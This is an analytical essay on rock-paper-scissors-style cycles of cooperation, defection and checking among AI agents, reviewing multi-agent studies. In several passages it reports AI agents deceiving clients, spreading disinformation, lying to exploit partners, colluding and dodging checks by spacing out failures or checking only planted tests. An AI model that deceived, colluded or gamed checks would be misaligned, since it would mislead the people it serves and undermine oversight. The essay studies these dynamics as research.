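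Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part, which a single rating per agent explains, and a cyclic part, in which each agent's wins and losses cancel out. Suppose agent 1 beats agent 2 in 80% of games, agent 2 beats agent 3 in 80%, and agents 1 and 3 are even. The first two results are each 30 percentage points from even. Ratings of 10, 0 and −10 for agents 1, 2 and 3 account for 10 of those points in each pairing. The other 20 come from a cycle in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. Between agents 1 and 3, this cycle offsets agent 1's 20-point rating advantage.

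They also warned that a seemingly inferior agent may belong to a cycle the tests have only partly revealed. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would discard rock, although it would be useful once scissors appeared. They therefore measured the performance of whole populations. In games about dividing limited resources, training varied populations produced much stronger agents than self-play did.

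DeepMind put this idea into practice with AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how the agents trained in a league that kept frozen copies of past players as opponents. Three main agents learned to beat everyone, and practiced more against the opponents they had the most trouble beating. Three exploiter agents looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and six others looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. Over 44 days, the league grew to almost 900 players.

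In a smaller test, self-play produced agents rated almost as highly as those from the best method without exploiters. But they won an average of only 46% of games against their most difficult past version, compared with about 70% for methods that kept old opponents. In the full league, the mix of players that was hardest to exploit consisted mostly of recent ones, which suggests that training was not cycling through the same strategies. However, a league doesn't guarantee variety. In *TStarBot-X* (2020), a re-creation of AlphaStar's league, the main agent repeatedly settled on one of two early attacks within a few days.

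*Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) analyses selection and learning in a game that Balduzzi and colleagues used as an example. Each agent in the game is a point in a disc and beats those less than half a turn away in one direction. The paper notes that in zero-sum games with finitely many strategies, low-regret learning keeps changing the players' strategies unless one strategy dominates.

All of this work looks for cycles in who beats whom, but the hedger cycle is not of that kind. With B = 3, c = 1 and a hedging cost of 0.1, defectors outscore cooperators by 3 to −1 and hedgers by 0 to −0.1, while cooperators outscore hedgers by 2 to 1.9. Hedgers lose to both other types, so a league that ranked agents by wins would discard them. They can spread only because they earn 1.9 from each other, which matches between different types don't measure.

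The result is different if agents try to maximise their own payoff, whatever their opponents earn. Against a frozen pool with equal numbers of cooperators, defectors and hedgers, hedging earns 1.23 per encounter and the other two strategies earn 1 each. The pool doesn't change, so hedging remains the best choice and no cycle develops.

### Language models trained together in social dilemmas

In earlier experiments, separately trained agents often learned to defect. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) attributes this finding to 2017 work by Joel Leibo and colleagues. Language models might behave differently, because they learn cooperative norms before this training begins.

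Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this with several open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained the models by self-play in three games, using a standard policy-gradient method that rewarded each player for its own payoff. The first game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral names for the two actions. In the second, players divided hats, books and balls whose values both could see. In the third, Trust-and-Split, each player held rock, paper or scissors, and coins were worth ten times as much to the player whose hand won. Neither player could see the other's hand, so they exchanged messages before proposing how to divide the coins.

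Every model ended up playing greedily in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them at first earned more than greedy players do, then lost that advantage. In the other two games, some Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before collapsing. In Trust-and-Split, agents told the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins. Cooperation did not return after it collapsed, though a rise followed by a collapse could be one turn of a cycle.

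Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, a method that makes an agent's learning depend on how its partner has treated it. An action's advantage is how much better it does than expected. Standard training strengthens actions in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a term proportional to

(partner's advantage from the action) × (agent's own recent advantages).

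This term strengthens actions that benefit the partner when the agent has been doing well, and actions that harm the partner when the agent has been doing badly. Agents trained this way learned to play a strategy much like tit-for-tat.

The training also included frozen past versions as opponents, as in AlphaStar's league. The table shows the average reward per round with and without each part of the method.

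| Training method | Prisoner's dilemma | Hats, books and balls | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment with past versions | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Advantage Alignment without past versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Past versions without the extra term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Past opponents alone didn't prevent greedy play in any game, but they made a large difference to Advantage Alignment in the second game. Two of eight runs of the full method ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues tried another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

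The payoffs show whether these trained agents could form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. "Reciprocators" are the agents trained with Advantage Alignment. The cooperators and defectors are also trained models in Trust-and-Split, but they follow fixed rules in the second game.

| Newcomer and residents | Second game: newcomer / residents together | Trust-and-Split: newcomer / residents together |
|---|---|---|
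| Defector among cooperators | 141.7 / about 128 | 50.6 / 49.9 |
| Reciprocator among defectors | 82.0 / 82.5 | 26.2 / 27.5 |
| Cooperator among reciprocators | 102.7 / 109.8 | 37.1 / 41.6 |
| Defector among reciprocators | 86.5 / 109.8 | 30.0 / 41.6 |

A lone reciprocator, like a lone hedger, does slightly worse than the defectors around it. These averages imply that reciprocators would outscore defectors once they made up about 2% of the population in the second game and 10% in Trust-and-Split. But the loop probably lacks a step, because reciprocators partly exploit unconditional cooperators, which keeps cooperators from displacing them as they displace hedgers. This is uncertain because the averages vary considerably between runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, reciprocators cooperate fully with unconditional cooperators, so unconditional cooperators could still become common by chance.

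An agent's behavior also depends on whether its opponents are learning. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that an agent can treat others as part of a fixed environment if they are frozen, but not if they all learn at once. Piche and colleagues tested the frozen case by training a small model against the much larger GPT-OSS-120B in Trust-and-Split. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one, sometimes by lying about which hand won. But against a frozen opponent that reciprocated, a learner found that cooperation gave the highest payoff.

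### Why one shared model is not a population

If all twenty agents in the software company run on the same model, training on their combined experience changes all of them at once. No agent keeps the old behaviour, so the old and new behaviours can't compete to displace each other. Adding copies provides more data for each update, but all the copies still share one set of parameters.

The model's behaviour can still cycle during training, because the probabilities of its actions can rise and fall as strategies' shares of a population do. But all the agents would then change together. Hedgers on a grid can vanish from one area and survive in another, whereas if a single model loses the habit of checking during training, every agent loses it, unless the company has saved an earlier version.

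For a shared model, the direction of learning also depends on whose payoffs the reward includes. Suppose the model cooperates with probability x and meets a copy of itself. If each copy is rewarded only for its own payoff, and training treats the other copy as fixed, raising x reduces the reward at rate c. If the reward is the total payoff of both copies, raising x increases it at rate B − c. With B = 3 and c = 1, the incentive to cooperate is −1 in the first case and +2 in the second. Training on the total payoff can therefore lead to full cooperation without a cycle, but the model may then be exploited by other agents. When Piche and colleagues trained models on summed rewards, the models earned 49.9 with each other in Trust-and-Split but only 17.5 against greedy agents, which earned 50.6.

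Russell and colleagues show more precisely why differences between agents matter. They studied a large population of separately trained agents in a game with the donation game's incentives. When agents met at random, every population learned to defect. They then introduced a rule under which two partners stayed together only if both had cooperated. With two rounds per episode, cooperation initially grows if

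B × V − 2c > 0,

where V is the variance of the agents' probabilities of cooperating. An agent that cooperates gives up c in each round but is more likely to keep a good partner. If all agents are equally cooperative, V is zero and a new partner is as good as the old one, so there is nothing to gain by keeping a partner.

The variance of a probability can't exceed 1/4, so in this two-round version B has to be more than eight times c. Longer episodes relax the condition. Russell and colleagues started 1,000 simulated agents with identical probabilities. With a higher learning rate, random differences between the agents grew large enough for a group of cooperators to form. The population split into cooperators and defectors but did not cycle. Copies of one shared model could not split this way, because each update would change them all together.

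Agents can share most of a model and still learn separately. Piche and colleagues stored each version of an agent as a small set of weights added to a common model, so keeping many versions took little storage. If the company gave each of its twenty agents a separate set of these weights and updated each set only from that agent's experience, it would have twenty lineages again.

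## How deployed agents are selected and what a developer could do

Whether a cycle could run among deployed agents depends on who or what decides which agents stay in use. Hammond and colleagues see training as the most obvious selection pressure, because it adjusts a model towards whatever its developer rewards. After release, developers and users copy agents that perform well and drop the others, and regulators can ban some agents. Hammond and colleagues also warn that selecting agents by rank may favour aggression and deceit, because an agent then benefits when its peers do worse.

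### Five requirements and four arrangements

The hedger loop needs agents in distinct lineages, so that one strategy can shrink while another grows. Something has to copy the strategies with higher payoffs. Checking has to lower the hedger's payoff, or cooperators would never displace hedgers, and the check has to be right most of the time. Strategies that die out need a way to return. Agents should also mostly meet and copy the same few others, although a steady supply of mutants can substitute for this in a well-mixed population. Small populations need mutants most. Topaz notes that in some cyclic games, small populations tend to lose a strategy even when a large one would settle into a stable mix.

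The table compares these requirements with four ways of running agents.

| Requirement | One shared model | Several prompts or fine-tunes, with traffic sent to the best scorer | Agents that revise their own instructions or memory | Customers choosing among developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct lineages | No | Yes, until one version gets nearly all the traffic | Yes, if each agent keeps its own instructions | Yes, though several firms may use the same model |
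| Copying by payoff | No, training changes every copy together | Yes, often very strongly | Partly, since each agent learns mainly from its own results | Weak if customers can't judge results |
| Costly but reliable checks | Possible, but copies may share blind spots | Possible, but a price on tokens discourages them | Possible, and some agents adjust checks to a partner's record | Difficult for most customers |
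| Returning variants | Only through exploration or saved versions | Only if the developer keeps or creates them | Yes, an agent can change again | Yes, through new firms and releases |
| Limited mixing | No | Not if any job can go to any agent | Yes, if teams are stable | Partly, if customers stay with a supplier |

No arrangement meets all five requirements by default. Self-revising agents in stable teams probably come closest. None of the experiments and deployments described below is reported to have produced a rock-paper-scissors cycle, but most could not have done so.

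### Sending traffic to the best scorer

Suppose the software company keeps one cooperating, one defecting and one hedging version of its agent. Each week it sends most jobs to the version that scored best the week before and splits the rest equally between the other two. Agents meet each version in proportion to its share of the jobs. The parameters are B = 3, c = 1 and α = 0.1.

If each reserved share is below 10%, traffic moves from hedgers to cooperators to defectors and stays with the defectors, because the few remaining hedgers meet each other too rarely to outscore them. With 5% reserved for each version, fewer than 6% of acts are cooperative. If the reserved shares are somewhat above 10%, hedgers take the lead and keep it, because there are always enough defectors to make checks worthwhile. With 12% reserved for each, about 79% of acts are cooperative. At these payoffs, traffic never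 keeps cycling among the three versions.

The closest test of this arrangement is an experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues in which new agents inherited reworded prompts from profitable ones. In one market, agents lost 500 currency units for a wrong answer and paid nothing for tokens. In another, they paid one unit per token and nothing for mistakes. Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market and fell from 37% to 10% in the second, although nobody told the agents how they earned or lost money. Surviving prompts in the first market included an instruction to double-check calculations, while some in the second forbade any reasoning. A company that charges its agents for tokens but doesn't count their mistakes could eliminate hedgers in the same way.

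Distinct lineages also disappeared quickly. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, all the final agents descended from a single founding prompt. Control runs that replaced agents at random gave another encouraging sign for hedgers, as accuracy drifted from 38% to 67%. This could be due to chance, but it suggests that a language model that rewords prompts may add care as readily as it removes it. The experiment could not produce a cycle because its agents never dealt with one another.

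In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) studied 25 agents that did interact. The agents, built on five models, bought and sold work such as data analysis. A buyer inspected the finished work, then paid between half and all of the agreed price. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. Agents that paid a larger share of the agreed price tended to end up wealthier, and pairs of agents traded in both directions far more often than chance would predict. Lasting partnerships, which help hedgers on a grid, can therefore form without a developer imposing them.

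The main runs lasted 24 rounds, which allowed at most four replacements, too few for a cycle to appear. When Liu and colleagues sped up replacement sixfold, the quality of work and the agents' wealth fell sharply.

Stronger selection also made outcomes worse in Huynh and colleagues' simulations. When all six agents played in one group, it concentrated the population on Qwen3-235B at every risk level, and groups almost never reached their target. A company that shifts traffic faster towards the top scorer therefore won't necessarily get better work.

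### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Self-revising agents don't need a developer to copy them. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six language models competed for contracts in 50 business scenarios. A client chose between two bidders based only on their statements, without knowing what either could really do. After a session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

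When the prompts did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after the revision, and the share of its turns that contained a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%. The other five models also won more often and deceived more often. Giving the revision a goal changed the results somewhat. After revising its instructions with honesty as the goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract and made deceptive claims in about 40% of its turns. Honest strategies transferred less well to unfamiliar scenarios, where Qwen3-Max won 67% of contracts after revising for honesty and all of them after revising for deception.

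Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but that goes beyond their evidence. They allowed only one revision, so they couldn't test whether deceivers would resist other strategies in the long run. The client also had no way to check a claim, so nobody acted as a hedger, and the experiment doesn't show whether checks would have brought honesty back.

### Customers who choose among developers

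Users and developers form two populations, and the cycle runs between them. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who decide whether to adopt an AI system and whether to pay to monitor it, and developers who decide whether to pay for safety. Unsafe developers save the cost of safety but face a penalty when users adopt their product.

The payoffs form most of a cycle. If developers are safe, users who adopt without checking earn more than users who check. If nobody checks and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety, unsafe developers earn more than safe ones. If enough users check and stop using unsafe products, safe developers can earn more again.

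But the last step can fail. If unsafe products are harmful and every developer is unsafe, users do best by adopting nothing, and a developer that becomes safe pays for safety without gaining any customers. If unsafe products are still useful, users may keep adopting them without monitoring. Bashir and colleagues found both outcomes in the long run, and a third in which users widely adopt safe products. The third requires a penalty larger than the cost of safety, and monitoring cheap enough for users to do it at least occasionally. Such a penalty breaks the loop because it prevents unsafe developers from spreading among trusting users.

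Customers who can't check may reward the wrong things. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. One training method reinforced the message most of these people preferred. A second, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what they thought of both messages.

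The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the number of percentage points above an even split that the trained model achieved against its untrained version.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
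| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misconduct increased in nine of ten cases when populist rhetoric and the encouragement of harmful behaviour are also counted. The increases were often large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. People also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 56% of 925 comparisons, so the gain in sales was not limited to simulated customers. However, the audience never learned from being misled, so more careful buyers could not return, as a cycle would require.

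Real customers may not notice which agent serves them better. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. The employees carried out the trades from one version, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel versions, some people had the stronger model, Opus, and others had the weaker Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price in the market was $12.

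Yet of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If customers chose agents this way, the better agent would win about 61% of comparisons, so selection would be fairly weak. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices once Anthropic accounted for higher asking prices. The market had no copying or replacement, so it could not show a cycle.

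### What a check costs and how often it fails

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) simulated an escape room in which four agents each solved part of a password. An agent could pay one coin to check a teammate's part, or enter the whole password and risk dying if it was wrong. If nobody entered a password, the game eliminated an agent at random. Three agents ran on the same model, while the fourth followed a script that set its reliability. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

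| Model | No memory of earlier games | Partner always reliable | Partner failed in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Perret and colleagues define trust as reduced monitoring, and by that definition four of the six models clearly learned to trust a reliable partner. In the cycle, this corresponds to moving from hedging towards cooperating, and the models did it within a few games, without anyone copying or replacing them. When a reliable partner began to fail, they checked more again. The experiment did not include a partner that noticed the reduced checking and took advantage of it.

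A defector could also draw fewer checks by spacing out its careless work. After two failures in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable partner. When the same two failures were far apart, it aimed 24% at that partner, about the same as after a single failure.

Besides their fee, checks can do harm by causing delay. The model that never learned to trust did worst in every scenario with failures, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision. Requiring a check of every script could similarly delay work so much that the delay did more harm than the mistakes.

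In the *Diagon* market, contracts for a single task were unprofitable because agents spent too many tokens on bidding, choosing a contractor, judging work and deciding on payment. Liu and colleagues therefore put ten similar units of work into each contract. In the hedger's game, checking ten jobs at once cuts the hedging cost per job to a tenth, but the check may miss one bad job among nine good ones.

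Buyers recognised excellent work and obvious failures, but their payments for work in between had little to do with its quality. They also underpaid for 14% of adequate work. Some of this underpayment may have been deliberate. If it was all by mistake, the rate of false alarms would be close to the 13% error rate that, in the earlier example, raised the share of hedgers needed to displace defectors from 5% to 16%.

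A simulated second-hand marketplace shows how much depends on the quality of the check. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) let 100 agents trade and, in some runs, told 20 of them to exploit the others. Averaged over five models, these 20 agents earned $33 a week, compared with $20 under ordinary instructions. They completed 370 sales of goods that were unavailable or in worse condition than they had stated. In 356 of these sales, the buyer had inspected the item before buying it, but the inspection only returned a quality value stored with the listing.

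The researchers then recalculated earnings as if each of these inspections had revealed the problem and the buyer had refused the item. Exploitative agents would have earned $18.18 and ordinary ones $17.65. A reliable inspection would remove nearly all the profit from cheating, but the simulated one let hundreds of bad sales through.

Other safeguards can fail under competition. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), combining reputation scores with warranties nearly eliminated deception when sellers faced higher platform fees or debt. But during a price war, deception was about as common with both as with reputation scores alone.

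### Rewarding what an agent does for others

A developer that controls its agents' scores can remove the dilemma instead of relying on checks. Suppose selection counts an agent's own payoff plus s times its partner's payoff. Against a cooperator or a defector, cooperating lowers the agent's score by c and raises it by sB, so it pays if

sB − c > 0, or s > c/B.

With B = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third. The table shows the scores at s = 0.4, with a hedging cost of 0.1.

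| | Cooperator | Defector | Hedger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 2.80 | 0.20 | 2.76 |
| Defector | 2.60 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Hedger | 2.70 | −0.10 | 2.66 |

Cooperators have the highest score in every column, so they take over from any mix that includes them. Defectors can no longer displace them, and cooperation doesn't depend on hedgers or a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

The partner's benefit is hard to measure. If the software company's logs capture only half of the debugging that a tested script saves, the weight s has to exceed two thirds. If they capture none of it, no weight is large enough. Accuracy collapsed in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, which illustrates what can happen to a benefit that no one measures.

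Ranking the two agents in a pair against each other has the opposite effect. This is equivalent to setting s to −1, because each agent's score is its own payoff minus its partner's. An agent then gains c + B = 4 by defecting against a cooperator, instead of 1.

Giving an agent credit for its partner's payoff can also reward collusion, such as when a reviewer approves a colleague's untested script. The company should therefore base the credit on whether the script works for whoever uses it, not on the colleague's score. This method applies only to agents whose selection the developer controls, so another firm's defectors could still exploit the cooperators that the method produces.

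### What happens when a developer removes every defector

Suppose instead that a company keeps the ordinary payoffs and removes every defector it finds. The remaining agents are half cooperators and half hedgers, with a hedging cost of 0.1. Everyone now cooperates, so hedgers earn 0.1 less than cooperators. Under the replicator equation, the hedgers' share after t units of time is

H = 1/(1 + e^(0.1t)).

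This falls to one third after about seven units, when e^(0.1t) = 2. From then on, a returning defector earns more than the cooperators and can spread. Purging the defectors removed the only reason to check, which left the population unprotected.

Longer periods without defectors do more lasting damage. In any mix of the three strategies, the hedgers' payoff exceeds the population average by

(B − c)DH − α(1 − H).

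Since D can't exceed 1 − H, this is negative whenever H is below α/(B − c). Hedgers then keep declining no matter how many defectors appear, unless mutation or the developer adds more hedgers.

| Hedging cost α | Hedgers fall below one third | Hedgers become too few to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | After 69 units | Below 0.5%, after 529 units |
| 0.1 | After 7 units | Below 5%, after 29 units |
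| 0.2 | After 3.5 units | Below 10%, after 11 units |

The company could avoid this by replacing the defectors with tests. Hedging scores higher than cooperating when an agent meets careless work in more than α/c of its encounters. If slightly more than 10% of scripts contained a deliberate flaw, and missing one lowered an agent's score by 1, agents that checked would keep their advantage. If hedging lowered the score by only 0.01, flaws in just over 1% of scripts would be enough. The company would know where the flaws were and could repair them before anyone used the scripts. But if agents could recognise the tests, selection would favour those that checked only the planted scripts.

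### The case for and against relying on a loop

The main attraction of a loop is that it needs no central monitor. Each hedger checks its own partner, so nobody has to keep a list of defectors or measure B for the whole population. This matters most when agents belong to different companies, because no single developer can then set the weight s or inspect every agent.

A loop may also resist takeover by a single type, because each type's success helps the next type spread. Regular encounters with defectors would expose hedgers that could no longer respond to carelessness. Hammond and colleagues recommend using varied agents and underlying models to protect against shared failures, and a lasting loop would preserve some variety of behaviour.

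The same mechanism works only if the population always contains some defectors. At the balance point with a hedging cost of 0.1, they make up 10% of the population, and about one in nine encounters is between a defector and an unsuspecting cooperator. That might be tolerable when defecting means running a careless script that wastes an hour of a colleague's time, but not when it could mean deleting a customer's database.

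The population also wouldn't stay at the balance point. In the earlier example with twenty agents and rare mutations, all of them were defectors 37% of the time. If an irreversible accident happened during one of those periods, a good long-run average would not undo it.

A developer could try to limit the swings. Hammond and colleagues list possible ways to stabilise groups of adaptive agents, including pauses, a return to earlier strategies when behaviour crosses a threshold, and limits on how large and frequent updates can be. The software company could, for instance, restore a saved group of hedgers whenever defectors exceeded 20%. But to count the defectors, it would need the central monitor that the loop was supposed to make unnecessary. With such a monitor, it could probably do better by scoring agents on the benefits they provide to others.

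Collusion is harder to fix because the conditions that protect hedgers can encourage it. Hedgers do better with lasting partnerships, but *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) cites evidence that language-model agents tacitly collude when an auction repeatedly matches them with each other. Hammond and colleagues describe a case outside the laboratory, in which German petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing algorithms. In markets with two competitors, the stations' margins rose by 28%, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to collude.
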